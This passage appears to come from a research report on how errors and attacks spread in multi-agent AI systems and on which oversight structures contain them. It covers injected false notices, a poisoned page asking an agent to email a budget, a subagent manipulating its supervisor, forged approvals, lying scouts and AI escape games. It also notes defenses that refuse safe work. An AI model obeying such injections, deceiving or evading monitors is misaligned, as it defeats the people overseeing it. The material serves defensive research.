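At these rates the error fades in the tree and grows in the star, because no agent in the tree has more than four contacts. This favors an intermediate layer, but only if tasks and reports keep going back and forth. If each reader reports once and nobody sends a follow-up, the error doesn't circulate, so the single-pass calculations for chains and trees apply instead.

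The rule predicts whether an error will keep multiplying, but in a one-way chain an error can reach the final agent without multiplying. The chain's eigenvalue is zero because no message ever returns. Yet when Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in a chain of five agents, an average of 92 percent of agents had repeated it by the fifth round.

The experiments also do not test the threshold. In the codeword runs, the fitted correction rate never exceeded 2.5 percent, so every network with feedback was far above the threshold. In attack runs where a filter slowed the spread, the condition still predicted growth, but only 4 to 18 percent of agents held the error at the end, presumably because growth was slow and the runs were short. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic for early analysis and warn against treating it as a calibrated prediction.

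### Hubs, leaves and wording

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of an error's entry point in two agent teams, built with the popular programs LangGraph and CrewAI. Each team was a star network with a supervisor and workers. The researchers put the error in one agent's standing instructions, as a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved.

| Program | Infection rate, error starts at the supervisor | Infection rate, error starts at a worker |
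|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

This result and the star experiment in *Corrupting Ties* make the center's advantage one of the better-supported findings about entry point. The two experiments used different content and models, and in both the center influenced the outer agents far more than any single outer agent influenced the center. A team lead is the center of a small star, so it may be nearly as valuable to an attacker as the orchestrator, at least within its own team.

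Networks with the same shape could still produce different outcomes. In a separate test, the attacker could insert only one message. When that message presented the false claim as company policy, the attack succeeded in every LangGraph run but in only 32 to 52 percent of CrewAI runs, even though both networks were stars. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs route and reuse messages differently. Wording mattered even more. Without the appeal to policy, the same false claim succeeded less than 12 percent of the time in nearly every setting, whatever the shape of the network.

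### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest comparisons of agent architectures, compares 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, with equal computing budgets for single agents and teams. It reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a central orchestrator 4.4 times. There was no attacker, so the errors were the agents' own.

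It is easy to read this as saying that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. The current version of the paper rules that out. It defines the factors as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. It puts the ratio that most readers will have in mind, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper imply even smaller differences:

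| Architecture | Extra-work factor | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized (agents debate as peers) | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid (orchestrator and peer messages) | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized (orchestrator and subagents) | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The extra-work factor also explains little about performance. Once Kim and colleagues account for other features, such as how efficiently each architecture uses its turns, the factor's main effect is close to zero and not statistically significant (p = 0.66). The factor has the same value for a given architecture on all six benchmarks, so its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of the architectures' other differences.

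The remaining disadvantage for independent agents is modest, and it arose because the program joined their outputs without comparing them, so any agent's mistake went straight into the answer. This doesn't contradict cascade theory, where independent verdicts help only if someone counts the votes. The orchestrator in the centralized teams did compare its subagents' work, and those teams overlooked information they had already established in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 24.1 percent for independent agents.

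The kind of task made a larger difference than the architecture did on average. Centralized teams did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate questions, but 50 percent worse on planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

### Why more links help in some studies and hurt in others

In *Corrupting Ties*, fully connected groups and meshes barely reacted to one to three biased answers. By contrast, teams that shared one conversation were completely infected within three steps in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that unsupported claims spread least in rings, more in fully connected networks, and most in networks where a few hubs have many links.

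Much of the conflict can be explained by how many wrong messages it takes to change an agent's mind. Suppose that each of an agent's sources is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. With one source, the agent is wrong 20 percent of the time. Adding links to three more sources raises that to 59 percent if a single wrong message is enough to convince the agent, but lowers it to 2.7 percent if it takes at least three.

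The type of injection largely determines which kind of agent receives it. An agent that has just read a person's record can weigh its own opinion against a biased answer. An agent that has to load a data file has little basis for judging whether the file has moved, so one notice saying it has may be enough to convince the agent. An attacker who injects an instruction to email the budget also needs only one agent to obey it.

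The order of events also matters. In the dense networks of *Corrupting Ties*, all five agents answered alone before reading the others' answers. When the researchers replaced an agent's answer only after that first round, the agent was more likely to return to its original view in the next round, particularly in the fully connected network. The outer agents in the star and the later agents in the chain had no earlier answer to return to. The study's comparison of dense and sparse networks is therefore partly a comparison of whether agents had first answered alone.

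How the group reaches its final answer can hide or expose the remaining errors. With four of the five agents in the mesh biased after the first round, about 10 percent of Qwen3-8B's individual decisions changed, but only 5 percent of the majority votes did. The star and the chain had no vote to offset such changes. Xie and colleagues counted how many agents repeated the error or checked whether it appeared in the finished product. A majority of sound agents does not prevent one agent from writing a bad line of code, and emails usually go out without a vote.

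In a third case, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents whose behavior followed rules extracted from four language models. After the agents had settled on a shared name for something, a minority that never changed its mind tried to replace that name. For most of the models, the minority needed fewer members to succeed when agents met only their network neighbors than when anyone could meet anyone. A small group can dominate a neighborhood more easily than a whole population. Hubs were again the best place to attack, since a minority placed there could be one-sixth the size of a randomly placed one.

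| Study | What entered | What the agents had to set against it | What decided the outcome | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chataigner and colleagues | Biased answers, for one round | The full record and, in dense networks, an earlier answer | Majority vote in dense networks | Weakened the bias |
| Xie and colleagues | A false notice or a codeword | Little or nothing | How many agents repeated it, or whether it reached the product | Spread the error to nearly everyone |
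| Passaro and colleagues | Agents that never change their minds | An established convention | The name most agents came to use | Made most populations harder to tip |

These studies differ in too many ways to prove that the three factors explain the whole disagreement. A direct test would inject the same claim into the same networks, with and without a first round of independent answers, and score both the individual decisions and the vote.

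*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that adding links also adds messages unless researchers fix a communication budget. If each agent can send only a fixed amount, more links mean less exposure per link. Even without a budget, an agent that reads many messages may respond less to each one. In the codeword experiments, the fitted spread rate was 67 percent per link in the star and 37 percent in the fully connected group. Multiplying these rates by the networks' eigenvalues (2 and 4) gives the two networks almost the same power to spread the codeword (1.34 and 1.48), although the fully connected group had more than twice as many links.

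According to a survey, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), sparse connections reduce the influence of both harmful and useful messages, while dense connections increase it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility* describes earlier work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors but still let useful information through.

A company could add links to the purchasing system by giving the three team leads a shared conversation. The ninth reader's lead could then warn the other two directly if the reader noticed the hidden request on the maker's page, but the invented failure rate would reach them just as quickly if the reader believed it. The other two leads would have no evidence of their own about that maker, since their readers had opened other pages. Asking each lead to judge before hearing from the others would therefore help only if the company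 also assigned the same maker to more than one team.

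## Whether more layers of review catch more

So far the three team leads in the purchasing system have mostly relayed reports or lost parts of them. A company could also have them check reports, for example by sending a reader back when a figure has no source. Each layer then adds a chance to catch a fault before it reaches the orchestrator. On this argument, a deep hierarchy should be safer than a flat one, even though retelling loses some detail on the way up.

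Layers of review also let a few people supervise many agents. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose AI systems that report to one another and to people much as employees of a business do. They compare the person at the top to the chief executive of a large company, who cannot manage thousands of employees directly. She meets with a few managers, who summarize the company's work for her and review their own staff in the same way. She can also ask for more detail, including from people further down. AI systems would act as middle managers and write reports that people can understand.

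Critch and Krueger point out that the number of supervised agents in such a scheme grows exponentially with depth. If every supervisor checks five agents, four layers contain 780 agents, and the person at the top still reads only five reports.

They would rather have people at most levels than only at the top, partly because the law can punish individuals who neglect their duties. They also warn that the institutions running the system might involve too few people, to work faster or to avoid accountability, and that the reports might be rationalizations rather than descriptions of what the AI systems did. The proposal includes no experiments.

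### What a second approval costs

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models how the mistakes of several reviewers combine. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers both approve it. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it alone. If each reviewer approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

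Suppose each reviewer of pump reports approves 20 percent of the faulty ones and 95 percent of the sound ones. If a report needs approval from three independent reviewers, only 0.8 percent of faulty reports get through (0.2³), but 86 percent of sound reports do (0.95³). If one approval out of three is enough, nearly all the sound reports get through, along with 49 percent of the faulty ones.

Whether another approval is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that nine in ten reports are sound. For every 1,000 reports, a second required approval stops 16 faulty ones that the first reviewer missed and wrongly rejects about 43 sound ones. It is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty report does at least 2.7 times as much harm as losing a sound one. The ratio has to be about 13 for a third approval and about 60 for a fourth. A report that could cause the budget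 to leak might justify three or four approvals, but one that might contain a slightly wrong price probably does not.

Mixed structures can do better on both counts. If two separate pairs of reviewers examine each report, and a report passes when both members of either pair approve it, 99 percent of sound reports and 7.8 percent of faulty ones get through. Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough layers of this kind, only the cost of reviewing keeps selection from being almost perfect, provided each reviewer does better than chance and the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

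Adding a reviewer may also change how strict the others are. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models reviewers who choose their own standards. Under the paper's assumptions, reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy, because each knows that somebody else also checks every accepted project. The lower bar is the most profitable choice in the model. AI reviewers might not respond this way, but a company that measures a reviewer's miss rate when it works alone cannot assume the rate will stay the same once the reviewer's instructions mention a second check.

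### Faults that fool every reviewer

Now suppose that half of the faults each reviewer misses would fool every reviewer. Out of 100 faulty reports, 10 then get past everyone. Each reviewer also misses 10 of the other 90, independently of the other reviewers. Requiring three approvals lets through the 10 that fool everyone and about 0.1 of the rest, or 10.1 percent in total. That is more than twelve times the 0.8 percent expected if all misses were independent.

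In the table, the last column assumes that one in ten reports is faulty before review.

| Approvals required | Faulty reports accepted, independent misses | Faulty reports accepted, half of misses shared | Sound reports accepted | Faulty share of accepted reports, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 95% | 2.29% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 90% | 1.35% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 86% | 1.30% |
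| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 77% | 1.42% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 10.0% | 60% | 1.82% |

When some faults fool every reviewer, a second approval provides nearly all the benefit that extra approvals can. Requiring more than three makes accepted work worse on average, because the additional reviewers keep rejecting sound reports by mistake while those faults still pass.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) presents a more general version of this model. Wrong answers differ in how easily they fool a reviewer, just as an attacker's texts differ in how well they survive a hop, so later reviewers mostly see the wrong answers that are hardest to catch. In one of Han's examples, half the answers start out wrong, each reviewer catches 70 percent of wrong answers, and any two reviewers' verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five approvals, 4.7 percent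 of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share expected if the verdicts were independent. After ten, 1.8 percent are still wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected with independent verdicts.

Han tested the theory on synthetic data, so these figures illustrate how large an error assuming independence can cause, but they don't measure any real set of reviewers. A company could estimate the correlation for its own reviewers from just two verdicts on each of a sample of wrong answers. Those answers need to come from the agents under review, because a reviewer may be excellent at finding errors that a researcher planted and poor at finding the ones its own model tends to make.

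An attacker can deliberately get several copies of a model to miss the same false claim by testing many wordings, because a wording that gets past one copy will probably get past the others.

### How much AI reviewers have in common

Copies of one model share the same training and its gaps. In a large group, they often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model started on a software project at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name.

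*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports the most extreme figure for shared failures, which comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues. When one instance of a model handed work to another instance of the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions where at least one failed. If two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of faults overlapped that much, requiring a second approval would reduce the share of faults that get through only from 20 to 19 percent. Part of the overlap may exist because a bad hand-off makes the second agent fail, which is less of a problem for a reviewer that can start afresh. Switching to a different model reduced the association between failures, but switching only the vendor did not.

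Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models' errors are more alike when both models are accurate, or when they have the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A company that upgrades all its reviewers might therefore have fewer misses in total, with a larger share of them common to several reviewers.

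Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much shared errors reduce the information provided by a panel of ten AI judges. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to 4.6 independent ones, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than five. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons, one AI system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

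Software engineers met this problem long before language models, when they tried to make programs reliable by having separate teams write versions independently and then comparing them. Knight and Leveson found that such versions did not fail independently, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent experiments that repeated theirs with coding agents and also found substantial shared failure. The paper points out that an engineering standard for independent checking requires technical, managerial and financial independence, and that two organizations could meet all three requirements while using the same AI model. It recommends measuring how often the particular pair fails together.

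Reviewers can also rely on the same evidence. If three models from different developers review the ninth reader's report without opening the maker's page, their different training cannot make up for a source that the report leaves out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of AI monitors that approve actions, in which every attack that worked reliably came through a shared source of evidence.

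### A second opinion from another model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly tests mixed reviewers. It uses 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. The reviewer was the same model, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One review by the original model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. Reviewers from different models also overlapped less in the errors they found. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was as different from the original model as any outside model, but it did no better than the original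 model.

Song kept no raw outputs from the same-model reviews, so those results are harder to check. All the errors were planted, which by Han's argument may make copies of the original model look better than they would on their own mistakes. The mixed pair still missed more than two in five errors, so the 20 percent miss rate in the examples above is optimistic for work of this kind.

The order of reviews seems to matter too. In an earlier pilot, Song arranged a worker, a verifier and a director in sequence and let the later agents see the earlier conclusions, which they only confirmed. Three such approvals provide little more evidence than one because, as in a long information cascade, the later agents add little evidence of their own.

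### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

The reviewers discussed so far have been roughly as capable as the agents they check. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider the case where a weaker system has to oversee a more capable one. One proposal is nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. The stronger system then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the system people want to control.

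When a report needs three approvals, a faulty one gets through only if all three reviewers miss it. Nested oversight, however, works only if every step succeeds. If three independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of success, all three succeed 51 percent of the time. Adding steps can still help, because each overseer then faces an opponent only slightly stronger than itself.

To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues treat each one as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated E₁ beats a player rated E₂ with probability

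1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning 91 percent of the time. In their model, a system's skill at either role usually rises with its general ability, up to a plateau, but the rate can differ between overseeing and evading.

For example, suppose that an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91 percent of the time, that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. The formula then gives these results:

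| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 267 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 6 | 133 | 82% | 31% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

In this example, four steps are best, because fewer steps leave too wide a capability gap at each one and more steps let the small risks add up. If evading oversight is easier than overseeing when two systems are equally capable, splitting the gap doesn't help and one step is best.

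Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games against one another and fitted the ratings to the results. They then calculated the chance of success when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly their opponent | 13.5% |
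| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The chances of success generally fall further as the ability gap grows.

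These numbers depend on several strong assumptions. The researchers ran only single steps and multiplied the results, which treats the steps as independent. They acknowledge that dependence between steps could either compound errors or reduce them. For instance, if two steps that each have an even chance always succeeded or failed together, both would succeed half the time instead of a quarter. But an overseer that has gone wrong might help the next system evade control. The models in the games played roles assigned by a prompt, and their general ability scores came from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. The calculation also assumes that skill keeps rising linearly with general ability.

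The model is more relevant to a company that uses a cheap AI system to monitor an expensive one than to the purchasing system, whose orchestrator is probably at least as capable as its readers. In both cases, it matters whether checking is easier than evading. An overseer that can open the maker's page and search for the laboratory test has an easier task than one that must judge from a report's wording whether the test exists.

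### When the supervisor is the target

The calculations for layers of review assume that a reviewer has a fixed miss rate, but the agent under review writes some of the text the reviewer reads. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that hierarchy alone is not enough, because supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they monitor or join the same feedback loops. Their paper is conceptual, but experiments now support part of the concern. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Show-Up Attack* that a malicious subagent could get all six frontier models they tested as supervisors to expand its role beyond its assigned work.

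Supervisors also have trouble judging honest and dishonest sources together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent used reports from four scouts to make a series of decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a set rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. As this rate increased, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models on the routing task fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85 percent. The reports in the purchasing system do not overlap, so no honest report would contradict the ninth reader's.

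Another experiment tested whether peers correct one another when one of them holds the decisive fact. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. After a discussion, groups of most models chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of cases, compared with about 85 percent for groups of Mythos 5 agents. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because of how they shared and weighed what they knew.

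If one reader finds evidence against a pump maker that everyone else favors, a layer of peer review could therefore lead the group to dismiss it. Anthropic points out that the two experiments call for opposite corrections. More suspicion protects an agent from a liar but makes it less willing to believe a lone dissenter who is right. Simply telling a supervisor to be more skeptical, or more open-minded, would fix one problem and worsen the other.

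Peer review can still be part of a productive system. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, review one another's findings and submit them to a separate arbiter. The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. The arbiter decided only whether each finding was new and valid, a narrower question than whether to trust a colleague. The experiment did not include a group without peer review, so it does not show how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

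### The person at the top

In Critch and Krueger's proposal, checking by agents grows exponentially, but the person at the top has the same number of hours however deep the hierarchy is. A full five-layer tree in OpenClaw could hold 3,905 subagents. If each requested one approval and the person spent 30 seconds per request, the approvals would take more than 32 hours.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this kind of saturation, in which the demand for oversight grows faster than people can intervene, among the main ways that multi-agent systems can fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that users who face repeated requests for approval stop looking closely at what they approve. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents also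 take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

A summary can also influence the reviewer before they check anything. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. The purchasing manager whose report begins with a recommendation is therefore in much the same position as a late agent in a cascade.

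Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows with use, because relying on AI systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. They trace the idea to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as the system does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own accounts, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose these skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend designing interfaces that slow people down at important moments, rotating overseers, and having them practice to keep up their skills.

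Good review by agents makes this harder in one respect, because it is difficult to stay attentive through a long run of sound reports. In the earlier example with shared misses, about one in 77 reports is faulty after three approvals, so someone who reads ten a day would meet a faulty one roughly every eight days. Nearly all of these would contain faults that fool every AI reviewer. A person may well notice them, since human blind spots are probably different, which makes the person's attention unusually valuable at this point.

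What the person gets to read also matters. If the manager sees only the orchestrator's recommendation, a different way of thinking is little help, because the words that would have raised a doubt were lost two layers below. Critch and Krueger's chief executive can question people further down. The purchasing manager could likewise open the ninth maker's page and look for the laboratory behind the 0.2 percent, which might take ten minutes. But nothing in the recommendation suggests checking that page rather than the other eight.

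## Which structures keep oversight effective

Instead of adding reviewers, the purchasing company could limit what each agent may do, require reports to include their sources, or let the manager see any page an agent has read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Choosing a model that resists injections makes failure less likely. Removing the reader's access to email limits the damage, even if the poisoned page has completely fooled the reader.

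### Authority that narrows at every hop

In several current products, subagents inherit most of their parent's permissions. A company could instead give each subagent only the permissions its task needs, and use ordinary software to ensure that no agent passes on permissions it does not have. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes existing digital tokens that suit this purpose, because any holder can add restrictions to them but nobody can remove any.

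*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a grant that specifies the agent, the purpose of the task, the kinds of data it may carry, what it may do with them, where it may send them, and how many further hand-offs it may make. A subagent's grant can leave out entries from its parent's lists but cannot add any. Cancelling a grant cancels every grant below it, so a subagent that starts work after the user calls off the job can do nothing.

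Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves what this achieves in a chain. Let an agent's scope consist of permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted kinds of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When a parent with scope 1 delegates to a role with scope 2, the child receives

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

so permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate. Each agent also inherits what is left of a damage budget. The resources that an agent could harm are therefore always among those its parent could harm, however long the chain is. Unlike the arithmetic of relay rates, this holds whatever the agents say to one another. But the theorem covers one chain at a time. Nine readers with the same small permissions could together do nine times the damage of one, unless they share a budget.

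Muruaga tested the system as if an injection had already worked, using software that inserted the attacker's chosen action straight after the agent's first legitimate one. On the AgentDojo office tasks, the system cut the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from between 75 and 100 percent to zero, and that of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 percent. Most of the protection against theft came from forbidding certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential files and then emailing an outsider. The system also blocked legitimate work, so task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions.

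In tests by Tran-Truong and colleagues, the grants caused no legitimate tasks to fail. In conversations between agents, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9. In a companion test, a simple list of allowed destinations reduced leaks as much as the grants did. The grants did better only when the user had cancelled the task or the agent was sending the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

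All nine remaining leaks went through a public code review page, where the agent was supposed to post. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check that ignores content can prevent such leaks, because the check has to treat a secret and a harmless comment alike. A monitor that searched messages for the secret stopped these leaks, but in a related test it let through only 20 percent of legitimate tasks.

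Both systems depend on someone writing the rules correctly. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside address to the permitted destinations, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. When Muruaga removed one forbidden combination in another benchmark, data theft rose from zero to 39.9 percent.

Checking permissions takes well under a millisecond in both systems, but issuing them can be slower. According to *CAPMAS* (2026), one common standard needs a request to a central identity server at every delegation, which would add twelve requests in the purchasing system. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the grant it passes on, and the software checks the whole chain of signatures from the bottom up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the agreement on narrowing authority comes from a few early sources and is not yet a settled consensus.

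### The confused deputy

Narrow permissions do not stop a weak agent from persuading a stronger one. The ninth reader can't send email, but its report might convince the orchestrator to send one. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988: a program with little authority gets a more powerful program to misuse its own. Checking the orchestrator's permissions would not reveal the problem, because the orchestrator is allowed to send email.

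*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem with four agents. A Supervisor, which is ordinary software, passes each task to a Researcher that retrieves documents. A Validator then approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and Validator ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model. The team ran each of 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks three times per condition.

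In the first attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals, so every trial bypassed review by design. The experiment measured what happened after the bypass. With no further checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe action.

The researchers then put two checks in front of the Executor. One required a signed, single-use token tied to the task. The other checked the proposed action and the data it would touch against a written policy. The forged approvals kept arriving, but the share of unsafe actions that went ahead fell from 100 percent to zero.

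The policy provided all the protection. Using only the signature check gave the same results as no defense, and using only the policy gave the same results as using both. The attacker held the signing key, as someone who had taken over a real Validator might, and could produce valid tokens. A signature proves who approved an action, but not that the action is permitted. The signature check might still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the study did not test that case.

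The policy check is an example of structural authorization, in which ordinary software decides whether an action may go ahead, regardless of any agent's judgment. The policy does not take the retrieved documents as input, so an attacker gains nothing by making them more persuasive.

In the second attack, a retrieved document falsely stated that a reviewer had already approved the task. The forged approval made the Validator too strict. It approved none of the unsafe actions, but it also rejected 49 percent of the safe ones. The two checks could not correct this because they have no way to restore an action the Validator has rejected. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt a company's work could exploit these false rejections.

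Adding an Observer, another call to the same model, reduced the problem. The Observer deleted claims of prior approval from the Researcher's summary before the Validator read it. The share of tasks wrongly blocked fell from 49 to 7 percent. The Validator approved about one in 24 unsafe actions because it no longer saw the obvious forgery that had made it more cautious, but the policy stopped all the unsafe actions it approved.

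The study used one model and a blatant forgery, and a subtler one might have fooled both the Observer and the Validator. The policy should still work against a subtler forgery, but only if the policy is correct. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the policies, and the policies matched the researchers' own safety labels on all 60 tasks. A company writing policies for thousands of kinds of action will make mistakes like the ones Tran-Truong and Muruaga introduced on purpose.

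In the purchasing system, a policy that allows email only to the purchasing manager would protect the budget from the poisoned page. It would not protect against the invented failure rate, because the system is meant to recommend a pump maker.

### Labels that survive a summary

A label giving the source of the failure rate would help the orchestrator judge it, if the label reached the orchestrator. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested the effect of losing such a label. AI monitors read a note saying that an action, such as giving a contractor access to company data, was authorized, and then had to approve or refuse the action. When Hu removed the wording that marked the note as an unverified claim, approval of risky actions rose from 6 to 98 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48 to nearly 100 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

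The label can disappear without an attacker. Summarizers stated the authorization as fact in 10 to 13 percent of cases, and models that compressed notes for storage did so in 36 to 90 percent. After one summarization step and one compression step, three small open models approved 57 to 81 percent of the risky actions, compared with at most 5 percent when the label was intact.

With a better summarizer, the label marking claims as unverified survived 98 percent of the time, yet the monitors still approved 43 to 48 percent of risky actions. When they could see the label, the same monitors also refused between 47 and 100 percent of safe requests. Instructing monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but others remained vulnerable or refused legitimate requests. Hu concludes that software should attach the status to each claim as structured data.

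*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) specifies a rule for this but does not measure its effect. A summary inherits the source tags of everything it summarizes, so no agent can remove a tag by rewording the text. Applying the rule to whole reports, however, soon makes the tags uninformative. Every report in the purchasing system comes from the web, so the orchestrator would see all nine sources attached to everything. Tagging individual claims would separate the ninth maker's figure from the others, but the software would have to track which sentence came from which page. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which models lose labels when they paraphrase, but treating everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted could block much of an agent's useful work.

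Some systems therefore use labels to control actions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, which separates an agent's plan from the data the agent handles and restricts how outside data can affect its behavior. In such a system, the pump maker's page could supply a price but could not add sending an email to the plan.

### Originals and direct access

An agent that can open the original doesn't have to rely on what earlier agents chose to keep. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this matters with 56 small games whose rules the players had to discover. Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with eight agents that played one round each. Each of the eight left the next a note of up to 300 characters, long enough to state all the rules.

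Across the six models tested, including current ones, 19 to 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history was lost when that history was passed on through notes. When the writer of each note could consult the record of every earlier round, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Passing on the complete record removed the loss. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. Most of the loss therefore came from summarizing summaries, and a team lead could avoid much of it by working from the readers' saved pages.

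Originals also matter when instructions pass down to subagents. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator failed to pass on a detail that its coding subagent needed in 29 of 292 projects. On compliance tasks, the affected projects averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. A link to the user's full request is easy to include. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) goes further by having hand-off records point to stored originals that no agent's message can rewrite.

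If the orchestrator opens the ninth maker's page itself, though, it reads the attacker's exact words. It would be safer to send a fresh agent, without access to the email or the budget file, to answer one question about the saved page, such as who measured the failure rate.

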